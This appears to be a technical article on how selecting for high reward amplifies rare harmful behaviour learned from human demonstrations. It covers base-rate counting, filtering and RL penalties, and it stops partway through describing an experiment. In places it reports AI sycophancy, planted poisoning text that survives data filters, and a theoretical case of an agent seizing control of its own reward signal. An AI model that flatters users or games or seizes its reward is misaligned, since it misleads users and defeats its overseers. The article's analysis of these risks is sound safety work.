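# How selecting for high reward amplifies rare harmful behaviour learned from human data

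## What selection does to a policy learned from people

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying recorded human behaviour. Each recording, called a demonstration, might be an operator guiding a robot arm through a task, an hour of a driver's steering, or a page someone wrote. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions of what the person did next match the recordings as closely as possible. The resulting policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in a given situation. A policy trained only by imitation, before any selection for good results, is called the base policy.

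Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. It was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many different robots. Language models are pretrained in the same way, on text instead of movements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what a model produces at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then moves on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might.

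A policy trained to imitate people copies whatever they did. If one support agent in a few thousand lied to customers to close tickets, a faithful base policy will lie at roughly that rate. Imitation is never exact. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to acts its demonstrators would never commit, because it does not know enough to rule them out. Their analysis assumes the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid the bad outcome in question. The problem is harder when a few of the demonstrators did the harmful thing themselves, which is more usual with data from large crowds.

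Developers rarely stop at the base policy, because imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, as Amin and colleagues note. To do better, they select demonstrations or outputs that have a high score, called the reward. For a robot, the reward may depend only on whether it assembled the box, and in mathematics a proof checker can supply it. Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, so developers train a reward model. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r such that the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of two points means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

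A reward of this kind may differ from what the designer wants. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes such cases to preference data that give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general rule behind these cases, which is that selection makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward outputs. They apply the rule to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the proof covers any behaviour that an observer can flag in an output.

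### Four places where selection happens

Selection can begin before training, when developers filter the demonstrations. Developers of language models score web documents with a classifier and discard most of them. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, and *Gaperon* (2025) also selected the top tenth of its web corpus for its French-English models. In the standard method, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier learns to tell a curated collection from ordinary web text, and the developer keeps the web documents that look most like the collection. The score therefore usually measures resemblance to the collection, not harm. For recorded actions, *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes an equivalent called percentile behaviour cloning, in which the model imitates only the top X% of the data, ranked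 by how much reward each episode earned.

Conditioning on a high return, meaning a high total reward for the episode, keeps all the data. The model is trained on each demonstration together with its return. In use, the operator asks for a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the data. This is the main method of *Decision Transformer*. Amin and colleagues use a coarser label, a yes or no on whether an action was better than the policy's usual standard from that point. They prefer it to filtering because filtering discards data the robot could still learn from. Keeping the data matters to an auditor because the low-return behaviour presumably stays in the network, and a different label could bring it back.

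In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) reduces filtering and conditioning to one instruction: "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Russo proves that an exact version of this procedure never lowers the success rate. But the guarantee covers only what the designer counted as success, so it offers no protection against harms outside that definition.

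Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query. The model does not change, and every answer the user sees comes from the base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this property as preserving support. Best-of-n can therefore return a harmful act only if the base policy produces it, and the chance of drawing one depends on how rare the act is and how many answers are drawn. In rejection sampling, the developer also trains the model on the winning answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more for each prompt, which makes the effect of the selection permanent.

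Reinforcement learning changes the model directly. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process tends to run off into text that scores well and reads as nonsense, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

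The KL divergence here is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A large β means a weak penalty and hard selection. Lambert and many others instead multiply the penalty by β, so that a large β means a strong penalty, and a reported value is hard to interpret without checking the formula. According to Lambert, this penalty is the most popular control of its kind as of 2026. Developers usually keep the new policy close to a model that has already had instruction tuning, a further round of imitation on examples of questions and good answers. That model is the base policy for measuring amplification.

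### Base rate, selected rate and amplification factor

Three numbers describe how selection changes the frequency of a harmful behaviour. The base rate, p, is the share of the base policy's outputs that show the behaviour. The selected rate is the share after selection. The amplification factor is the selected rate divided by the base rate, so a factor of 10 means the behaviour became ten times as common, 1 means its frequency did not change, and 0 means selection eliminated it.

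In the example used throughout, 10 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Ranking all the outputs by reward and keeping the top tenth leaves 10,000. The harmful rate among these depends on how many of the 10 harmful outputs rank in the top tenth.

| Where the 10 harmful outputs rank | Harmful outputs among the 10,000 kept | Selected rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
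| All in the top tenth | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Spread evenly over the ranking | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| All below the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection raises the share of harmful outputs by discarding safe ones, without adding any harmful ones. At the shares in the top row, a service that answers a million queries a day would give 1,000 harmful answers a day after selection, up from 100 before. Chance also matters when the counts are this small. Even if reward is unrelated to harm, all ten harmful outputs will miss the top tenth about 35% of the time, so finding none there is weak evidence that the reward selects against harm.

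*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect of selection with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking at random is safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may end up choosing only among rotten apples. Quantilizers, policies that pick at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, are meant to limit this effect.

The same arithmetic applies to the other methods, because each multiplies the base policy's probability for an output by a weight. The amplification factor is the average weight over the harmful outputs.

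| Selection method | Weight on an output |
|---|---|
| Keep the top tenth | 10 inside the top tenth, 0 outside |
| Condition on success | its chance of success ÷ the average chance of success |
| Best-of-n | n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of base outputs that score no higher |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | e^(βr) ÷ the average of e^(βr) over the base policy |

These forms are idealised, since the best-of-n weight assumes that no two outputs tie and real training only approximates the reinforcement-learning weight, but they still show how differently the methods treat the same behaviour. Russo gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and that the base policy picks equally often. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of the better one by only 0.505/0.5, or 1.01. It would double the probability of a harmful shortcut that always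 worked on a task where people succeed half the time. Under best-of-16, a harmful output that scores at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as common, while one at the median almost disappears. With a KL penalty and β set to 2, a harmful output that scores one point above all the safe ones goes from 1 in 10,000 to about 7.4 in 10,000, and one that scores a point below them falls to about 1.4 in 100,000.

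The effect of selection also depends on which answers are ranked against each other. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, whereas a filter often ranks a whole dataset at once. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the five best answers overall yields two for one prompt and none for another. Ranking across prompts therefore selects situations as well as behaviour, and if harmful behaviour clusters in high-reward situations, that alone will make it more common.

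Ordinary text filters that don't target harm have slightly amplified it in measured cases. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter built on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but left 93.5% of the harmful ones, an amplification factor of 1.1. A filter built on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, removed 45% and left 69.3%, a factor of about 1.26. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filtering also made trained models more likely to generate toxic text, while toxicity filtering made them less likely to. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on quality but contained more profane and sexual content than the rest of the data. But keeping only the low-quality text also raised toxicity, so the quality score alone does not explain the pattern.

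### Malicious people, reckless people and planted examples

Harmful demonstrations come from different kinds of people, and selection treats them differently.

Human data can include people who do harm on purpose, such as a salesman who deceives buyers. Whether selection amplifies the deceit depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is sales revenue, deceit probably scores high. If raters read the conversations and notice the lies, deceit scores low and selection helps to remove it.

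Reckless people take gambles that usually succeed. A courier who runs red lights arrives early on almost every trip, but on a rare one hits somebody. Selecting for early arrival keeps the fast trips and discards the crash, so running red lights becomes more common in the data while the accidents it causes disappear. An auditor who counts accidents will see an improvement. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a small gambling game in which a safe action always gives a reward. A model that conditions on the winning return still gambles some of the time, however much data it has, because conditioning on wins excludes the losses from the same bets. Russo points out that successful recordings contain lucky draws from the environment, which a policy cannot reproduce by imitating the actions.

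Planted examples come from someone who wants to change what the model does, which is called data poisoning. That person can write the examples to pass data filters. In the tests of *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), FineWeb, a widely used pipeline for cleaning web text, kept 0.3% of real technical documentation but 1.6% of the sabotage text that imitated it. Text can also be planted through ordinary comment sections, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the share of pages with injected comments that survive filtering at 5.5%. Someone who plants examples can also choose how they score, whereas with malicious or reckless people one can measure how their behaviour tends to score.

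### The order of the steps

Each estimate needs the one before it, and the cheap ones come early. If the base rate multiplied by the worst possible amplification is already tolerable, there is no need to find out how harmful outputs actually score. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a filter that keeps the top tenth, that worst case is 1 in 1,000. A practitioner therefore works in this order:

1. Define the harmful behaviour precisely enough to flag it, and count it in the human data.
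2. Measure how often the base policy does it, since the policy's rate can differ from the rate in the data.
3. Compute the ceiling, the largest amplification factor that the selection method allows whatever the reward is.
4. If the ceiling is too high to accept, estimate the likely factor from the rewards that harmful outputs receive.
5. Check whether the reward depends on outcomes in which luck plays a part, and if it does, count reckless acts separately from accidents.
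6. Allow for repetition wherever the selected outputs go on to train the next model.
7. Ask who could have planted examples, and fall back on the ceiling for any data open to them.
8. Choose how hard to select, and what to remove from the data beforehand.

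## Counting harmful behaviour in human data

After defining a harmful behaviour, an auditor must decide how to count it. Researchers count harm per document, per token (a word or piece of a word, the unit language models read), per person or per decision, and these can give very different rates for the same data. Suppose the running example comes from 100,000 customer-service transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, and in 10 of them the agent tells the customer a lie that takes up 20 tokens. The transcripts come from 1,000 agents, with 100 transcripts each, and one agent told all ten lies. In 2,000 transcripts the customer asked a question that made lying tempting, and all ten lies answered such questions.

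| Unit | Harmful cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 200 of 100 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Transcript | 10 of 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agent | 1 of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tempting question | 10 of 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

The base rate should be counted in the units that the later selection step ranks. For a filter that scores whole transcripts, that is the rate per transcript. For a company that keeps only the transcripts of its best-selling tenth of agents, it is the rate per agent, and if the agent who told all ten lies sells well, all ten stay in the data. For best-of-n, it is the rate among answers to the given prompt. On a tempting question, 1 answer in 200 is a lie, and 16 draws will include at least one lie about 8% of the time. Using the rate per transcript would have given an estimate of 0.16%.

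### Web text

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages. The pages came in equal numbers from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two training corpora built by filtering Common Crawl. The prompt told GPT-4o to separate pages that promote harm, which the researchers call toxic, from pages that only discuss it, which they call topical.

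| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic, any type | 4.1% | 2.11% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any type | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

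The types add up to more than the totals because one page can promote several harms.

Common Crawl and FineWeb have similar overall toxicity, but the mix of harms differs. Sexual material is less than half as common in FineWeb, whose filters check for sexual and hateful keywords. Pages promoting self-inflicted harm, mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, are 1.8 times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. If the filtering caused that difference, its amplification factor for this type of harm was 1.8. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different pages, but it is a good reason to count each harm separately.

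Topical pages need a separate count because imitation learning copies the writer, and someone who writes about a harm is usually not committing it. Mendu and colleagues' examples include an encyclopaedia's history of American riots and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. A model learns to write encyclopaedia entries by imitating the first and guides for drug buyers by imitating the second. In FineWeb, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by almost three to one, so an auditor who counted every page that touches on harm could report a rate of up to 14.5% instead of 3.9%. The distinction is imperfect, since a crime novel may reproduce a swindler's patter word for word, and a model that imitates the novel can learn the patter too.

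A toxic page may also show a different kind of harm from the one being studied. More than half of the toxic share in Common Crawl is pornography, which does not show, for example, a support agent lying to a customer. None of these percentages can serve as a base rate for deception, sabotage or fraud by an AI assistant.

Keyword searches are bad at distinguishing pages that assert a claim from pages that deny or discuss it, so a count of matching pages would include them all. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for training corpora and used it to search part of an educational subset of FineWeb for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". Of the top five pages containing the exact phrase, one claims that Japanese data prove the link, one denies the link, and three cover court cases on the question.

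The counting method can change the result more than the choice of corpus does. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues, found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2% of the same archive, or only 1.4% with topical pages included. They describe the earlier method as keyword-based, which probably explains much of the gap.

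Their own labels also contain errors. Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of the prompt's toxic labels (its precision), and the prompt identified 79% of the pages they considered toxic (its recall). Recall was only 57% for ideological harm. Precision for self-inflicted harm was 59%, which casts some doubt on the 1.6% for FineWeb, though the test set had only 12 toxic pages of that type. News reports of hateful acts caused much of the confusion over hate and violence. The prompt also did far worse on other models, with a recall of 55% on Gemini 2 Flash and 3% on a version of DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who reuses a published prompt therefore has to measure its errors again on their own model.

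The test set also had a much higher share of harmful pages than the web does. Up to a third of its pages were toxic, because the researchers drew most of the test set from pages that an earlier prompt had flagged as suspicious. Precision is usually lower on ordinary pages because fewer of them are harmful. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, false alarms would make up about a quarter of the 4.1% for Common Crawl and nearly half of the 2.11% for C4.

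Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, propose that every dataset come with a safety report card. It would show how the documents score on a 0-to-5 harm scale and how often harmful phrases in 14 categories occur per million tokens. Counting per token makes sense for pretraining because a model learns from every token, so long documents have more influence than short ones. But a phrase count has the same weakness as a keyword search. Maini and colleagues also score each document with two classifiers and keep the worse score, to miss as little harm as possible. This suits a filter but will tend to overestimate a base rate.

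### People who misbehave repeatedly

A count of harmful documents or messages doesn't show how many people wrote them. The best-known data on this come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States in 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe plans to train later versions on the conversations. They note that when the two sides of a chat play similar roles, the human's messages can be used directly as text for the model to imitate. Rude messages from users would then be examples for the model to imitate too.

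Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, asked crowdworkers to judge messages that people had sent to a chatbot. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor, for reasons that included being off topic or making no sense, and found 42% of the poor ones rude or inappropriate. These rude or inappropriate messages made up about 13% of the total.

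The share of users who were trolls is a separate number, and Ju and colleagues do not give one. If trolls wrote all the rude messages and were rude 80% of the time, they made up about 16% of users. If they were rude 30% of the time, they made up 43%. (Both figures assume that everyone wrote equally often.)

Ju and colleagues found that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, and they tested whether software could use this pattern. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier learns from messages that simulated users submit and label as safe or unsafe. Half the users are trolls. In the standard version, trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time.

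| What happens to the trolls' data | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| There are no trolls | 4% |
| Nothing | 31% |
| Software removes suspicious messages one by one | 19% |
| Software removes every message from suspicious users | 23% |
| Software removes the worst users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 12% |
| All troll data removed, using the known answers | 8% |

Judging messages together with the people who wrote them worked best. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a score that combined each message with the sender's other messages also picked out the bad ones better than a score for the message alone. But no method beat ordinary training on data with one type of troll, who sent only unsafe messages without obvious bad words and marked them all safe. The count will miss people who take care to hide harm, and they may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

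Measuring the base rate therefore requires recording who produced each demonstration. One agent who lies in 10% of conversations and a hundred agents who each lie in 0.1% produce the same number of lies. The single agent is a different problem because a developer can remove that agent's data, and because a model that sees the start of one of that agent's conversations may continue in the same manner. The 50/50 mix in SafetyMix is an artificial setting for testing software, not an estimate of how common trolls are.

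### Driving logs

Self-driving systems learn from recordings of traffic, and several groups have counted how often people in these recordings break the rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of traffic scenes from six American cities. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit in more than 60% of cases, and speeds more than a third above it were rare. Just over half of drivers always kept a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead. The speeding count leaves out anyone travelling below 80% of the limit, so it describes freely moving traffic. Including queues and parked cars would have made drivers look more law-abiding.

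The worst violations are the hardest to count. In the data on following distance, cases became rarer as the gap between vehicles shrank, but more common again at the smallest gaps. Bogdoll and colleagues traced this increase to sensor errors that made two vehicles appear to overlap.

Labelling errors can greatly inflate a count of harmful behaviour. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) covers more than 360,000 nine-second scenes with traffic lights. According to the dataset's original labels, someone ran a red light in 15.7% of scenes. The figure fell to 2.9% after the researchers corrected the labels by inferring each light's colour from how the traffic moved, so most of the apparent violations came from wrong labels.

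Even 2.9% is not a reliable rate of red-light running. The correction assumes that cars crossing at speed probably have a green light, so it may turn some real violations into legal crossings. In simulated traffic, it also got 2% to 4% of the light states wrong, an error about as large as the rate. The 2.9% is also the share of scenes in which at least one vehicle ran a light, rather than the share of crossings. If ten vehicles cross in a typical scene, 2.9% of scenes is about 0.3% of crossings.

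Published figures for stop signs range even more widely. InsideEVs quotes Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy as saying that only 0.5% of people in the company's data actually stop. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. About 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled through and 5.5% did not stop at all. Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* reports that 17% of drivers stopped when there was no obvious conflicting traffic, and 68% when there was. Different definitions of a stop could explain some of the variation, since a car's sensors can register a slow roll that looks like a stop on film. The rest may come from how busy the road was.

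Behaviour this common needs different treatment from rare harm. If 99.5% of drivers roll through stop signs, selection can make rolling at most 1.005 times as common. Even before selection, a faithful imitator will roll through almost every time. According to InsideEVs, Tesla trained its system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

Breaking a rule is also not always harmful. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that drivers bend rules slightly to keep traffic flowing, and Tesla, in its safety case *Article 39*, asks European regulators for permission to exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. An auditor has to decide where harm begins. Depending on how broadly the auditor defines speeding, it can cover anywhere from very few drivers to as many as 40% of them.

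Tesla's document also gives rates per mile for manual driving. In North America, automatic emergency braking, which activates when a crash seems imminent, came on 119 times per million miles on highways and 344 times on local roads. In Europe the figures were 113 and 654. The base rate in a driving corpus therefore depends heavily on its mix of roads. To compare such a figure with a rate per document, an auditor can convert miles into clips. At 30 miles per hour a ten-second clip covers a twelfth of a mile, so a rate of 231 activations per million miles on North American city roads comes to about 1 clip in 52,000. Emergency braking is only weak evidence of bad driving, since another driver may have caused the danger. Tesla also describes its system as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans", which suggests its training data are safer than its customers' driving.

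### Code, chats and computer use

Nobody seems to have published a good base rate for vulnerable or malicious programs in public code. Part of the difficulty is that the rate depends on whether one counts projects or functions. If one function in a project of 10,000 has an exploitable flaw, the project is vulnerable but 99.99% of its functions are fine. Small excerpts are hard to judge because whether a flaw is exploitable may depend on code in another file. Vulnerable and malicious code also need separate counts, since most flaws are probably honest mistakes that turn up wherever people write code, while people who write malware try to hide it.

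There also doesn't seem to be a good recent figure for chats. The BlenderBot 3 numbers are four years old and come from a public experiment that attracted people who wanted to provoke the bot. They also count harmful messages from users, whereas a modern assistant learns to imitate the answers. The relevant base rate is the share of harmful answers among the examples that paid writers or other models produced, and developers would have to publish it.

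There seems to be no public count of harmful behaviour in recordings of people using computers, a newer source of training data. Behaviours worth counting include clicking past a security warning, pasting a password into a chat and entering false details to get through a form. Applying a rate from web text or driving would be a guess. A developer who holds such recordings can count these behaviours in a sample, and a larger sample allows the count to establish a lower rate.

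### How low a rate a clean sample can prove

Many audits find no harmful samples, which limits how high the rate of harm can be but does not show that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent samples are all harmless is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when Np is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N.

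| Samples, all harmless | Upper limit on the base rate | Worst case after keeping the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column matters when the data will be filtered by reward. Suppose a filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of documents, and an auditor doesn't know how harmful documents score. To be confident that at most 1 in 10,000 of the kept documents is harmful, the auditor needs to sample 300,000 unfiltered documents and find no harmful ones.

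The rule assumes that the auditor recognises harm every time. If the check has a recall of r, the limit rises to 3/(rN). With the 79% recall that Mendu and colleagues measured, finding no harm in 30,000 pages only shows that the rate is below about 1.3 in 10,000. The rate is also uncertain when the auditor does find harm. Ten lies in 100,000 transcripts give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000.

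The samples must also be independent, which they aren't if a few users send most of the harmful messages. Suppose an auditor finds no harm in 30,000 messages, 100 from each of 300 people. Applied to messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 harmful message in 10,000. But the auditor has sampled only 300 people, so up to 1% of all users could still be sending harmful messages. If a tenth of those users' messages are harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, ten times the apparent limit. Sampling one message from each of 30,000 people would avoid this problem.

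Harmful text is also clustered on the web, and Altemir Marinas and colleagues warn that small samples can miss these clusters. Their index covers whole corpora, including 1.5 terabytes of text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, and answers most queries in under two seconds. Searching a whole corpus removes the sampling error but finds only what somebody thinks to search for. Planted examples can affect a model even when their share of the data is far below these limits, so finding nothing in a sample or a search doesn't rule them out.

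### Why an accurate classifier miscounts rare harm

Few teams can read 300,000 documents, so most use a classifier. In a corpus of a million documents where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 90 harmful documents and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
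| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1% of the corpus, and under 1% of the flagged documents are harmful. An auditor who reported the flagged share as the base rate of harmful documents would overestimate it by a factor of 100. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 for half of the flagged documents to be harmful.

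A standard formula corrects for known errors:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In practice it is nearly useless at such low rates because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. If the classifier actually flags 1.1% of harmless documents but the auditor assumes 1%, the formula gives about 12 in 10,000. If the classifier flags 0.9%, the result is negative.

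A better method is to have people read a sample of the documents the classifier flags. A random sample of 2,000 documents from this corpus would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, so readers would usually find none. A sample of 2,000 flagged documents would contain about 18. That is 0.9% of the sample, which implies about 90 harmful documents among all 10,089 flagged. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives 100 in a million, the true rate. With only 18 cases the estimate could be off by more than half, but that is much smaller than the hundredfold error from counting every flagged document as harmful.

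The estimate still depends on knowing the classifier's recall, which is hard to measure on the corpus itself. The ten harmful documents that the classifier missed are spread among 989,911 others. Someone who reads 3,000 of those will probably find no harmful ones, and by the 3/N rule there could still be almost 1,000 missed documents, about ten times the number of harmful documents in the whole corpus. Auditors therefore have to test the classifier on harmful examples gathered some other way. Mendu and colleagues did this for the prompt that picked out suspicious pages for their test set. It caught all of the roughly 200 harmful pages they had collected through search engines. By the 3/N rule, its recall was at least 98.5%, provided that harmful pages in the crawl resemble those that search engines return.

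## Measuring how often the learned policy does harm

Counting the harmful demonstrations gives only a first estimate of the base rate, because selection acts on the trained policy's outputs, which can be harmful more or less often than the data. The policy's rate of harm depends largely on the prompt and on whether the situation resembles any in the data.

### How the prompt changes the rate

A language model continues the text it is given, which contains clues about the writer. In the customer-service example, one agent in 1,000 told all ten lies, lying in one of every ten conversations. Suppose this agent always opens with a certain greeting, which 1% of the other agents also use. About 9% of the conversations that open this way are the liar's, so a model that imitates the data faithfully will lie in about 1 in 110 of them. If the prompt contains enough of the agent's other habits, the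 rate rises towards 1 in 10, while the average over all conversations stays at 1 in 10,000.

| | Every conversation carries the same risk | One conversation in 1,000 carries all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the conversations at risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that 16 draws in a conversation at risk include a lie | 0.16% | 81% |
| Average rate if best-of-16 picks a lie whenever it draws one | 16 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

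Selection raises the average rate of lying less when the risk is concentrated in a few conversations, because the rate in any conversation can't exceed 100%. But a customer in one of those risky conversations would hear a lie four times out of five. An operator can also increase lying by accident. Standing instructions that tell the model to act as the company's best salesperson make it imitate agents who sell well, whether or not they are honest, even before a reward model has scored any answers.

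Small changes in wording can also change how often a model gives harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at getting harmful answers. They then estimated how often several safety-trained models would comply. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings.

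The rate of harm also depends on how the developer samples outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has learned, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Suppose an answer turns harmful only if a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is picked over a near-certain alternative. A temperature of 0.7 cuts the rate to about 1 in 500,000, and at temperature 0 the harmful answer never appears. Best-of-n needs varied answers, so a test at temperature 0 reveals little about how often best-of-n will find harmful ones.

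Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took the most likely token at every step. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Judging errors may explain part of the rise, because even a tiny false-positive rate produces some flags over 10,000 answers. They probably don't explain most of it, since the same judge flagged at least one answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 17.9% of the requests.

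### Acts that no demonstrator would commit

In all these cases, the harmful behaviour could have come from the data. But an imitator also can't rule out every act its demonstrators would avoid, and Cohen and colleagues show how selection can exploit this.

An ideal Bayesian imitator predicts the demonstrator's next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of many programs, each of which is a hypothesis about the demonstrator. Simple programs start with more weight, and every program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. Two programs that make the same predictions throughout the data keep the same relative weight, however much data arrives. They may still disagree in a new situation, and the imitator's prediction then combines both.

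A KL penalty keeps the selected policy close to the imitator, in the hope that this also keeps it close to the people being imitated. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the policy is far from the people. Suppose a trusted person never lies and the imitator lies once in 10,000 times. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.0001 nats, and training on the person's data can guarantee only that this divergence is small. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

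In their main theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider any reward function, any target below the highest achievable reward, and any kind of event that has not yet occurred. They prove that once the event occurs, some policy beats the target while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator for the rest of its run. The limit depends on the length of the shortest programs for computing the reward, recognising the event and specifying the target, plus a constant. It does not depend on how long the policy runs or how safe the demonstrators were.

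The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin. One program might predict that a person is always honest, while its twin predicts that the person will be honest until 2030 and then do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before 2030 fits both equally well, so it can never lower the twin's weight relative to the original. The twin starts with less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight. In 2030, the imitator therefore still assigns at least a fixed minimum probability to reward-seeking behaviour. An optimiser that adopts this behaviour incurs a penalty of at most 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) for each extra bit.

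More demonstrations help very little. Some new events occur during them, but there is always another simple one still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem assumes that the imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis and that no real computer can run. It proves only that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, and a given training process might never find that policy. The theorem also does not prove that such a policy does harm, though Cohen and colleagues argue that near-maximal reward is often a sign of bad outcomes, for example because a capable agent could seize control of its own reward signal.

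The limit may also be too high to matter in practice. If the extra instructions took 100 bytes of code, or 800 bits, the limit would be about 550 nats, while Cohen and colleagues' experiment used budgets of 10 and 20. The theorem gives a reason to distrust imitators in new situations, but an auditor can't use it to work out how often a particular model will do harm.

### The silent teacher

The experiment tested whether a real language model has the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the total KL divergence for the conversation within the budget.

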